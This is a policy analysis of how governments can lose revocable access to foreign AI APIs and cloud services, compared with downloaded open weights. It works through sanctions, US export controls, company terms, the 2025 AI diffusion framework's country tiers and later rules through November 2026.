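# Revocable AI Access and Irrevocable Open Weights: What Recipient States Can Rely On

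## What does a state receive: an API, a cloud or a set of weights?

Access to an AI model is revocable if the supplier can withdraw it after the user has come to depend on the model. Many governments use advanced AI on these terms because few countries have a company able to train a leading model. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) lists mainly the United States and China, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to join them. The United States and China are the main supplier states because their laws govern most of the leading developers, cloud companies and chip makers. States that depend on them are recipient states, and these include most developing states.

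Some developers instead publish their models for anyone to download, and a state that has downloaded a copy can keep it. The difference matters for diplomacy as well as IT. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would reward developing states with access to the technology if they accept limits on it, and that reward is worth less if the giver can take it back.

### Weights, inference and access

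A current AI model is stored as a set of files full of numbers called weights. The model is a neural network, a web of simple computing units arranged in layers, and the weights set how strongly each unit acts on the others, as the second *International AI Safety Report* explains (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Training adjusts the weights repeatedly against examples, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, but copying them costs almost nothing. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which the American company Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable disk.

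Inference means running a trained model. A computer takes in a question, passes it through the weights and produces an answer. This requires both the weights and suitable chips for as long as the service runs, so a foreign supplier can control the weights, the machines, or both.

An API, or application programming interface, is a set of rules that lets one piece of software communicate with another. The customer's program sends a question over the internet to computers that the developer or its partner controls, and receives an answer. The customer never receives the weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that an API provider can block a user at any time and that the model behind the API can change without notice. The paper counts the power to block as a benefit of APIs because it lets a provider stop misuse. That power also lets a provider choose which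 countries to serve. According to Dennis and colleagues, in January 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT or its API in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria or Venezuela, and Anthropic excluded the same countries plus Libya and Myanmar.

Cloud access means renting computing power in a provider's data centre. The customer decides what to run there, which may be another company's model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Open source also requires things like the training code and the freedom to use the model for any purpose. Meta's Llama models are open-weight but not open source, because they come with restrictive licences and without training code. Weights alone are not a service. Tan and Vincent (2025) call them "inert" until someone supplies the computing, local adaptation, tools and interface, which in practice limits their use to people with capital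 and engineers.

### One helpline, four arrangements

Schoemaker's *The Off-Switch Problem* mentions a public-service pilot that was building a citizen helpline on a foreign model when access stopped. Suppose a social affairs ministry runs a similar helpline. A citizen texts to ask whether she can draw a widow's pension while working. The ministry's software finds the relevant rules in its own documents and passes them, with her question, to a language model. The model writes an answer in her language, and the software sends it to her phone. The ministry owns the documents, the phone number and the software, but it may not have the model or the machines the model runs on.

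If the ministry starts with a foreign API, the developer can shut down the helpline within hours, either for a breach of its terms or because it has decided to leave the country. The developer's government can do the same by ordering the developer to cut off access. In June 2026 the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company had to disable both models for every customer. After such a cutoff, the ministry keeps everything it owned before, but its helpline software can no longer reach the model. It can move to another company's API, or to a weaker model from the same company if the order spares that one, as the June order did.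 It then has to test the answers again, since a prompt that works on one model may fail on another, and a wrong answer about a pension does real harm. If the new company is subject to the same government, switching protects the ministry from the first company's commercial decisions but does little to protect it from another government order.

If the ministry runs an open-weight model on a foreign cloud, the model's developer can no longer cut off access, but the cloud company can suspend the account about as quickly as an API provider can. The exposure that worries a writer in Lawfare, of health care and benefit payments resting on foreign-owned infrastructure, therefore remains even though the model is openly available. After a suspension, the ministry can download the same weights again and run them elsewhere, with the same behaviour as before. This works only if it kept its own copies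 of what it added: the records of past conversations, the document index, and any version of the weights it had adapted to local languages. Anything stored only in the suspended account would be lost. The ministry also needs another place to run the model. Schoemaker cites an estimate that three US firms hold around 85 per cent of the Canadian cloud market, and a Canadian ministry that moved from one of them to another would still rely on a provider subject to American law.

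The usual term for this arrangement, "self-hosting", can mislead a buyer. Solaiman and colleagues use it both for a model on one's own hardware and for a model on rented cloud machines. The grouping makes sense for describing who does the technical work, but the two setups carry very different risks of a cut-off.

The ministry might instead license a closed model and have it installed in a domestic data centre. Vendors sell such products to governments as "sovereign AI", though *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) found that most are built on foreign technology. The machines are in the country, but a company abroad owns the rights to the model. As Schoemaker puts it, hosting a server locally "is not the same as governing what runs on it". How quickly the company can stop the helpline depends on the engineering and the contract. If the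 software must regularly fetch a new key from the vendor, the helpline fails when the current key expires. If the installation runs with no outside connection, the helpline keeps working, and the vendor can only withhold repairs and sue. A buyer would want to know before signing which arrangement it is getting. In either case the ministry keeps its data, machines and trained staff, and perhaps a working model that it no longer has a right to use and may be unable to inspect or move.

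Last, the ministry downloads open weights and runs them on machines it owns. Nobody abroad can stop the helpline by sending an order or closing an account, so it works the same after a cut-off as before. Bengio and colleagues treat it as a safety problem that no one can recall all the copies of a model after its public release. Websites that host models can take down the page, but this only hinders people who have not yet downloaded the weights.

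The ministry has also taken on work that the API provider used to do. If researchers find a flaw in the model, a closed provider can repair it for every customer at once, whereas the ministry has to notice the problem and install the fix itself, if there is one. It pays for hardware in advance, several hundred thousand dollars for a large model at early-2025 prices, and needs people who can keep that hardware running. It also gives up some quality, since Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones. For a helpline that mostly restates rules from the ministry's own documents, last year's model may well be good enough. The lag matters more to a state that wants AI to defend its networks against attackers using this year's model.

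A ministry can combine these options. It can pay for the foreign API in ordinary times and keep downloaded weights, with machines to run them, as a fallback. That costs more than either alone, and it works only if someone tests the fallback before it's needed.

### Access as an inducement

In an access bargain, states accept limits on AI in return for access to AI or its benefits. The limits might include common safety standards, inspections of data centres, or a duty to help enforce another country's export controls.

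Common rules face a collective action problem, since all states may gain if all follow them, yet each has a reason to ignore them. Dennis and colleagues add that states with small AI sectors may stay out if they fear that joining would stunt their own industry. Offering access to AI in return gives states more reason to join and comply. The usual precedent is Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to contain the risks of its spread. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, likewise treats sharing AI resources as a way to draw in states that are not at the forefront.

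Under some proposals, a developing state would largely receive exemption from a restriction that the proposal itself creates. Belfield's (2024) *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an international agency that would certify each country's regulation of advanced AI, and a companion treaty under which countries without certification could not import the most advanced chips. A proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues, described in the treaty review, would have certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could impose new controls on technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, and then offer relief from them in exchange for concessions.

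How much access is worth as an inducement depends on what a state would get without the bargain. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, argue that AI on its present course may leave out billions of people, especially in poorer regions. Dennis and colleagues see the same danger but also think the market might spread AI widely by itself, which would leave less to bargain with. Their price example supports both possibilities. Moderate monthly use of one leading model through its API cost about $18 in early 2025, which was 9 per cent of monthly GDP per head in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia, but prices were falling fast.

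A supplier state that enters such a bargain has good reasons to offer an API and keep the weights. Through an API, the developer can watch for misuse and refuse dangerous requests, and the supplier can enforce the deal by cutting off members that break the rules. They lose these controls once they hand over the weights. But the supplier could also use its control over access against a partner that has kept its word. Dennis and colleagues describe two risks. Leading states could break a promise that recipients had already planned around, leaving them more vulnerable than if no one had promised anything. Or they could wait until a country's economy and public services relied on the models, then threaten to withdraw them unless the country adopted some unrelated policy.

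### The argument in premises

From here it is a short step to the view that developing states will not accept revocable access as payment. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. A foreign company or its government can cut off an AI service that a state already uses.
2. Nobody abroad can cut off weights that the state has downloaded.
3. Recipient states know this.
4. They will therefore discount promises of access, and will prefer weights.

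The way an API works lets its supplier cut off service. A negotiator also needs to know how far governments' legal powers to restrict access reach, and whether governments use them against countries that have done nothing to provoke it. The evidence is in US law on exports of chips, models and cloud services, and in the diffusion framework of January 2025, a US rule that ranked countries in three tiers for access to AI chips and closed model weights. The order of June 2026 is also evidence, and Schoemaker stresses that it applied to allies and adversaries alike.

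The claim about downloaded weights holds for the copy on the disk. Whether it holds for a working public service depends on chips, electricity and engineers, so it needs evidence on what states can actually run. The claim does not extend to next year's model. A state that counts on future open releases is relying on a promise again, and China's October 2026 draft export controls on model weights bear directly on how reliable that promise is. Free weights can also lead a state back into dependence. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that China's free models repeat what Huawei did in telecoms, with the supplier earning its money and its hold on the customer from everything sold around the weights. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter, presents open weights as protection against getting locked in to one provider. NVIDIA has an interest in this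 view because it sells the chips on which such models run. The two claims are compatible, since a ministry may be free to move its model to another provider and still be tied to the cloud, the tools and the support contract.

TechCentral's *After Anthropic ban, US battles 'kill switch' backlash* (2026) reported in July that US diplomats had instructions to counter claims that Washington can switch off AI models overnight, which is decent evidence that the fear had spread among recipient states. Growing demand for AI sovereignty, which Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* calls a widely shared priority, is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments also want sovereignty to support local industry, language and culture. Officials' statements specifically about cut-offs, and what their governments bought afterwards, are better evidence.

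The step most open to doubt is the one from fearing a cut-off to preferring weights, because a state can respond to that fear in other ways. Schoemaker wants governments to insist on open standards and exit rights, so that an application built on one model can run on another and a cut-off is only an inconvenience. Meinhardt and colleagues see the market for sovereign AI as diversification among suppliers, and they advise governments not to lose access to the best models in the pursuit of independence. Data & Society's *Rethinking AI Sovereignty in and from the Majority World* points out that most governments cannot match the computing or engineering behind commercial models, which makes running their own a worse choice for some of them, even allowing for the risk of a cut-off. A state may also discount a promise of continued access without rejecting it. How much it discounts the promise depends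 on what recipient states have asked for and signed, and on whether any guarantee can make withdrawal slow or costly enough that they would rely on the service anyway.

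## Under what powers can foreign access be cut off?

A government can order foreign access cut off under sanctions or export control law, and a company can cut it off under its own terms of service. These routes differ in who decides, how much warning the customer gets, and whom the customer can ask to reverse the decision.

### Sanctions

US sanctions prohibit dealings with a target, which may be a whole territory, a company or one person. The president declares a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) then writes the detailed rules, keeps the list of targets and licenses exceptions. The prohibition covers services, so it can apply even if no software crosses a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, told a cloud provider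 in an opinion that its service fell outside those controls, but that the provider might still need an OFAC licence for certain destinations or persons.

In July 2019, for example, developers in Iran and Crimea found that GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, had restricted their accounts because of US sanctions. The restrictions also covered Cuba, North Korea and Syria. Users lost access to their private projects and paid features, but public projects stayed available. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, wrote that, as the company understood the law, it could not warn users in advance. People whom GitHub had wrongly placed in a sanctioned territory could appeal, and the others could recover a private project by making it public. The restrictions on Iran lasted about 17 months, until GitHub announced in January 2021 that it had an OFAC licence to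 offer its full service there.

The case of the International Criminal Court is less clear. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions over the court's investigations of American and Israeli personnel, and the Treasury listed its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court during the process that disconnected Khan. Both sides agree that he lost the account but dispute whether Microsoft or the court disconnected it. Neither has said publicly how much warning he had or whether the account was restored. In principle OFAC could have licensed the service. The court sought another supplier, and in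 October it confirmed that it would replace its Microsoft office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state.

Sanctions can also affect a company in a country that rejects them. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which the Russian oil company Rosneft holds 49 per cent. On 22 July Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara. Nayara said that Microsoft gave no notice and cut the refiner off from its own data and from software it had paid for in full. It argued that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension, and India recognises only UN sanctions. But Microsoft also does business in the EU, which gave it a reason to comply. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services by 30 July. The timing suggests that the lawsuit helped, though the court never ruled on whether Microsoft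 had been entitled to suspend them.

For a recipient state, Nayara is the most worrying of these cases. The company runs one of India's largest refineries, and an American supplier carried out a third jurisdiction's order against it even though India was under no sanctions. Because the order did not come from the United States, a promise from the US government alone would not have covered it.

### Export controls and the letter to one company

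The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US government regulate exports of goods, software and technology. Under the Export Administration Regulations, whether an exporter needs a licence can depend on the item, the destination, the user or the intended use. If the government refuses the licence, or takes months to decide, the customer goes without, even though a licence requirement is not formally a ban.

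The Commerce Department can impose such requirements quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) states that the Act allows the department to list foreign persons and uses that it considers a threat, restrict exports to them, and change the rules without first inviting public comment. In September 2025 the Bureau extended restrictions on listed companies to firms in which they own at least half, then suspended the change in November. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027. If a listed Chinese company is the majority shareholder of a telephone company in a developing state, the telephone company could therefore come under US export controls, drop out of them and come under them again without any change in its own conduct.

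The fastest instrument is the "is-informed" letter, in which the Bureau tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The Bureau can send one without first writing a general rule, and others may learn of it only if the company discloses it. NVIDIA received one in August 2022 covering sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China, and reported it to investors. The Bureau issued a general rule on such chips that October.

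The June 2026 order to Anthropic used the same kind of letter. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a note from an American law firm, calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The diffusion framework had been withdrawn by then, but according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the underlying authority in the 2018 Act and the regulations remained intact. The end of the framework therefore did not assure other states of continued access.

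A foreign customer has little recourse against a letter of this kind. The letter binds the supplier, and the supplier normally applies for the licence. The 2018 Act also exempts these decisions from the statute people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies in court, although constitutional claims remain possible. A claim against the supplier is no easier, because the law required the supplier to stop the service. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that existing plans for vendor failure did not cover a vendor that is working normally but has no power to restore the service.

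### Why remote use had not counted as an export

Until 2026, one could credibly argue that US export controls could not apply to an AI service. The regulations treat an export mainly as sending an item out of the United States, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside it. A customer who uses software on an American server receives only the software's output.

The Bureau developed this position in replies to companies. In its 2009 opinion, it reasoned that a firm renting out computing power does not ship the user any goods, software or technology. The service therefore fell outside the regulations, and the provider did not have to ask its customers' nationality. But if the provider also sent controlled software or non-public manuals to the customer, that would be an export. A provider would also need a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist missile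 work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the reasoning to software that customers use online without downloading. The question concerned foreign governments, most of which could receive certain encryption software only under a licence. The Bureau answered that a government could use the same software on a server in the United States without a licence. The user sends in data and gets processed data back, and the software stays on the server. A ministry that sends a pension question to a model in Virginia and gets text back is doing much the same thing.

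Online software companies came to depend on this view. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), another law firm's analysis, credits the 2014 opinion with letting the industry grow rapidly without treating each customer interaction as a possible export. But the firm also stresses that the opinions answered particular facts and that the Bureau never meant them as a complete set of rules for the cloud. The 2014 opinion found no export of software but said there might be an export of technology, a reservation that looks more important now than it did then. Unlike a word processor, which returns the customer's own document, an AI model can give the customer something new, such as a working method for breaking into a computer system. A lawyer defending controls on AI services could start from that difference, though the argument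 fits a model that writes attack code much better than one that answers questions about pensions.

Members of Congress thought the law needed changing. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), published by Senator Dave McCormick's office in December 2025, stated that the 2018 Act did not explicitly address remote access. The bill would let the Commerce Department require licences when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network in a way that could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Its main target was Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad, but Latham & Watkins read the wording as broad enough to cover many other technologies. The House passed its version by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) described the bill as still moving through Congress on 30 July,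 seven weeks after the government had used the existing Act against Anthropic.

The June order therefore rested on a power whose extent was in doubt. Woodward and Rogoyski say that it "stretched existing doctrine". If the bill's sponsors were right about the gap, there is a serious case that the order went beyond the Act. This doubt did not help customers, because Anthropic complied the same day. A company that depends on the government for other licences and contracts has strong reasons to comply before contesting an order, so a state cannot safely rely on its own lawyers' view that an order would be invalid.

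In November 2026 the Bureau regulated remote access to chips by a different method. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The embargoed countries include China and much poorer states such as Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The threshold for a data centre is equivalent to roughly 760 NVIDIA H100 chips, far more than a helpline needs. Because the licence requirement applies to the chips, the Bureau can influence whom a foreign cloud company serves without classifying the rental itself as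 an export.

The rule applies to existing customers too. Data centres that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". A cloud company that wants to keep buying American chips may well drop these customers. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the rule narrows the Bureau's old position on remote use but does not entirely overturn it. The 2009 and 2014 opinions may still protect an ordinary online service, but they are a weak basis for a long-term plan.

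### Why published weights fall outside

An open-weight model is in a much stronger legal position. The regulations do not apply to unclassified technology or software that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (*§ 734.7 Published*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the rule), and posting it on a public website is enough. Once a developer has published weights this way, a foreign ministry needs no American export licence to download them, copy them or pass them to a neighbouring state.

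The rule doesn't mention model weights, so applying it to them requires interpretation. Weights seem to fit no category in these regulations other than software or technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 diffusion framework also left open weights uncontrolled, covering only the weights of certain advanced closed models. The November 2026 rule removed even that classification. Some open-weight licences leave room for argument. Meta's Llama licence, for example, allows redistribution only under certain conditions, and a strict reader might question whether that counts as dissemination without restrictions.

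The exclusion is also only a regulation, and the Commerce Department has narrowed it before. Since 2020 it has not covered certain files posted online that a machine tool can use directly to make a gun. Model weights resemble those files in that a machine can use them directly, and the Department could try to write a similar exception for the weights of dangerous models. Such an exception might restrict new publication and make American companies less willing to help foreign users, but it would not retrieve copies already abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that US controls on encryption failed in the 1990s because the knowledge spread through academic publications and open-source software, and the government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000.

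The exclusion doesn't bind the Treasury, and it protects only what the developer has published. An American company may still have to deny a sanctioned ministry technical support, rented machines or a privately adapted version of the model. Similarly, in 2019 GitHub let people in sanctioned territories keep access to public code but cut off their private projects and paid services. China's own export controls, not American law, determine what a Chinese developer may publish.

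### A company's own terms

Developers reserve the right to change their lists of supported countries, and a customer in an unlisted country usually has no enforceable contract.

OpenAI had never listed China as a supported country, but developers there reached its API through intermediaries and tools that disguised their location. In late June 2024, they received emails warning that OpenAI would block traffic from unsupported regions from 9 July, about two weeks later. OpenAI confirmed to news organisations that it was taking additional steps but did not explain the timing. It set no end date and offered no appeal. Chinese competitors, including Alibaba and Baidu, offered free usage to developers who moved to their models. Microsoft said that eligible Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models through its own cloud, from data centres outside mainland China. A customer could therefore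 lose direct access to a model but keep using it through a reseller with different terms.

On 5 September 2025, Anthropic barred companies more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it does not serve, such as China. The rule applies wherever the subsidiary operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could compel such firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use its models to help develop competing ones. The bar took effect immediately and had no end date. A barred company could change its owners, which is rarely practical, or find another model. The telephone company with the Chinese majority shareholder would therefore have lost access even while the US government had suspended its own ownership rule.

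Both companies were following the general direction of US policy, and it is often hard to tell how far a supplier acts from conviction, commercial caution or fear of the next regulation. Even if a supplier state guarantees that it will not order a cut-off, the company can still leave unless the guarantee also binds it.

### How likely is a cut-off for a state under no sanctions?

None of these five pre-2026 cases involved cutting off a national government that was not under sanctions. The people and organisations affected were in sanctioned territories, were under sanctions themselves, or had ties to China. A finance minister in Ghana or Peru might reasonably conclude that the risk falls mostly on others.

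The cases cannot show how large the minister's own risk is, because only those that made the news are known, and nobody keeps a register of governments that quietly lost a service or never received one. Even a record with no cut-offs would be weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because a single order can cut off every foreign government at once, so their experiences are not independent. Suppose that 150 governments under no sanctions had used American models for three years, and none had lost access. Counting each government's year as an independent trial would give 450 trials and put the annual risk below 0.7 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If the right unit is a year of American policy, there are only three trials, and the annual risk could be as high as 63 per cent at the same level of confidence.

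## How did the 2025 US diffusion framework rank countries?

The US Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion would have rationed AI chips for most of the world, including states under no sanctions. The US government published the rule in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, and on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so its caps on chip exports never bound anyone. The framework still matters to recipient states because it is the most detailed plan the US government has published for dividing access to AI among countries it was not trying to punish.

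### The three tiers

The legal text uses lists of countries, which law firms summarised as three tiers. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of that text, lists the United States and 18 allies in the first tier: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The third tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. China and Russia were the main concern, but the list in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, also includes Afghanistan, Haiti, Somalia, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

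Every other country fell into the middle tier. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) counts about 120 countries with capped imports, though about 150 United Nations members remain after subtracting the other two tiers. The middle tier included most of the developing world, including India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana, Bangladesh and Peru. It also included Switzerland, Poland, Israel and Singapore, so countries in it were not necessarily poor or on bad terms with Washington.

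| Tier | Members | Advanced data-centre chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | United States and 18 allies | No licence for companies based there, after a written certification | No licence, subject to security conditions |
| Middle | All other countries | Licence, normally granted up to a national cap and refused above it | Licence, normally refused |
| Third | Macau and arms-embargoed countries | Licence, normally refused | Licence, normally refused |

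A company's tier depended on both where its ultimate parent was headquartered and where the chips were going. An Indian cloud company building a data centre in Germany would not have qualified for the German exemption. The framework also set no criteria for adding another country to the eighteen allies in the first tier.

### What a national cap would have bought

The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. NVIDIA's H100, the standard AI chip when the Bureau wrote the rule, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The rule allowed each middle-tier country a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. That equals about 49,900 H100s, which matches the official description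 of roughly 50,000 chips.

A total of 49,900 H100 chips could train a very large model. Chips in a training run typically reach about 40 per cent of their peak speed. At that rate, these chips would perform about 2 × 10^19 operations per second and complete 10^26 operations in 59 days. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which the same chips could have done in just over three weeks.

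They could also serve a whole population. Llama's weights take up 810 gigabytes, so each copy needs at least 11 H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each. In practice, a copy would use two servers of eight H100s, so the national allowance would have run about 3,100 copies. If each copy finished one helpline answer a second, a reasonable rate when it handles many users' questions together, they would produce about 270 million answers a day, enough for everyone in India to get one about every five days.

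The allowance was a cumulative total for three years and would have looked smaller by 2027. Because it counted performance, a country buying faster chips would have got fewer of them, about 22,000 in the case of NVIDIA's B200, the H100's successor. A state hoping to compete with the largest American developers would have used up its allowance early. The Bureau set no figures for later years because, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), national security requirements, geopolitics and the AI industry were still evolving.

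### Exemptions and authorised companies

The cap would hardly have affected a ministry that only wanted to run its own helpline. One exemption let any buyer outside the third tier import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. These purchases did not use up the national allowance, because the Bureau counted only licensed chips towards it. A middle-tier ministry could have bought the 16 chips for its helpline after signing a short statement, but the exemption was not open to ministries in third-tier countries such as Haiti and South Sudan.

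Larger projects could avoid the cap through company authorisations. A company from the first tier could apply to become a "universal validated end user", and one approval would let it import chips for data centres in most countries. It could place no more than 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any single country outside the first tier, and no more than 25 per cent in all those countries combined. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

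These chips did not count against the host country's cap either. An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 of them in Kenya, more than Kenya's national allowance, without using any of it. Kenya would have had far more computing power on its territory, but the company would have controlled it.

Companies from the middle tier could apply for a "national" authorisation, which covered one country at a time. Its limit rose from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. Applicants had to give the Bureau a list of their customers, accept inspections, and remove advanced Chinese chips and certain network equipment from their supply chains. They also needed an arrangement between their government and the United States. If either government ended the arrangement, the Bureau could revoke the company's authorisation and could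 also stop companies with universal authorisations from operating in that country.

A government could also double its national cap by giving the United States assurances. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes these as aligning a country's export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with American ones. This was effectively an access bargain in which the United States offered relief from a limit it had itself imposed, as Dennis and colleagues had feared.

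### Closed weights and a threshold that could rise

The framework also controlled model weights for the first time. It initially covered closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, according to another law firm's summary, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. A company based outside the first tier could not normally have obtained a licence for such weights. A first-tier company could have stored them in its own secure data centre in a middle-tier country and served customers from there. It might have kept the weights in Nairobi, for example, but a Kenyan ministry could not have bought a copy to run on its own machines.

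The control also applied to models made abroad. A Brazilian company that trained a closed model above the threshold on chips made with American technology would have needed a US licence to send the weights to another country. It could have published the weights without a licence, because the rule exempted published weights.

Open models also affected which closed models the rule covered. The rule exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model on an aggregate of common benchmarks. If a developer had published a model whose capability normally took 3 × 10^26 operations to achieve, closed models trained with fewer operations than that would have become exempt. This is reasonable, since there is little point in withholding a model when one of similar quality is free to download.

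It is uncertain how this would have worked in practice. On 20 January 2025, five days after the rule appeared in print, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which rivalled some of the leading closed models. By the usual estimate, training its underlying model took only about 3 × 10^24 operations. On a literal reading, a strong model that needed so little computing would not have raised the threshold. The Bureau offered to confirm for developers whether their models fell below the threshold, but the rule did not operate long enough to show how the Bureau would have decided such a case.

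Under the two exemptions, a middle-tier state could have imported closed weights only if they were roughly no better than those it could download free, or if they came from a smaller training run. This would have had the perverse effect of making an open model its only realistic choice if it wanted to hold a leading model's weights itself. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* reports a broader version of this concern among the rule's critics, who feared that competitors would fill the gap left by American suppliers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned in February 2025 that the caps would send customers to China.

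However, the framework put less pressure on states to adopt open models than this suggests. Its conditions for authorised companies allowed API access and rented inference, and would have barred them only if the United States imposed equivalent restrictions on computing at home. A ministry content to use a foreign API could have kept using the best closed models, so only one that already distrusted the API had a strong reason to choose open weights. The chip caps alone gave it no reason to prefer open models, since it would probably have wanted American chips to run whichever model it chose.

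### The case for the rule

Supporters could reasonably reply that few countries would have come near the cap. At about $30,000 each, 49,900 H100s would have cost $1.5 billion, excluding buildings, and drawn around 70 megawatts, including cooling. India announced in January 2025 that its public computing programme had secured about 18,700 AI chips, not all of them H100s. Private Indian buyers would have used more of the allowance, but if India's government was this far below the cap, Ghana's was not going to reach it. The most likely exceptions were countries like Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, which were building large data centres for foreign customers.

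Diversion was also a serious concern in those places. Chinese companies could not legally buy the best American chips, but they could try to get them through intermediaries or rent them in a third country. A national cap limits how many chips can be diverted through any one country, even if the exporting government fails to spot the front companies. In its preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau adds that advanced models could help people build weapons of mass destruction, attack computer networks or run mass surveillance. It also argues that these models could bring large economic and social benefits in the hands of approved companies with good security.

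These are good reasons to control large clusters, but weaker reasons to give Ghana and Malaysia the same cap, since their risks of diversion were so different. A uniform cap was simple to administer and spared the Bureau from accusing particular countries, but it put dozens of governments in a lower category because of a risk that most of them did not pose. The control on model weights had a separate justification, because a stolen or resold copy is almost impossible to recover.

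### A repeal that took eighteen months

The Bureau made the same complaint when it dropped the framework. According to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks, the Bureau said in May 2025 that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". It promised a formal repeal and a replacement.

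The promise took a long time to keep. The Bureau had announced its decision in a press release, which left the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations. In June 2025 Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce Department official, told an advisory committee that she would still advise companies to comply with the rules as published. "Either fix it or don't," she said, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). The Bureau sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026. Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows official records, reported its withdrawal two weeks later in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

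Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to examine the press release, as the law firm Pillsbury recounts. In May 2026 the office concluded that the press release was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until the Bureau submitted it to Congress. In *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) thought the practical effect was limited because the office cannot make the Bureau enforce anything. The framework's provisions were still in the eCFR on 7 August 2026.

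The rule of 19 November 2026 repealed most of the framework, including the control on closed weights. Morrison Foerster notes that the Bureau kept an exemption for chip manufacturing and the provision extending US jurisdiction to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, whatever their destination. For the eighteen months before the repeal, middle-tier buyers had depended on the Bureau's decision not to enforce a rule that had not been repealed.

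### Which chip rules depend on the country now?

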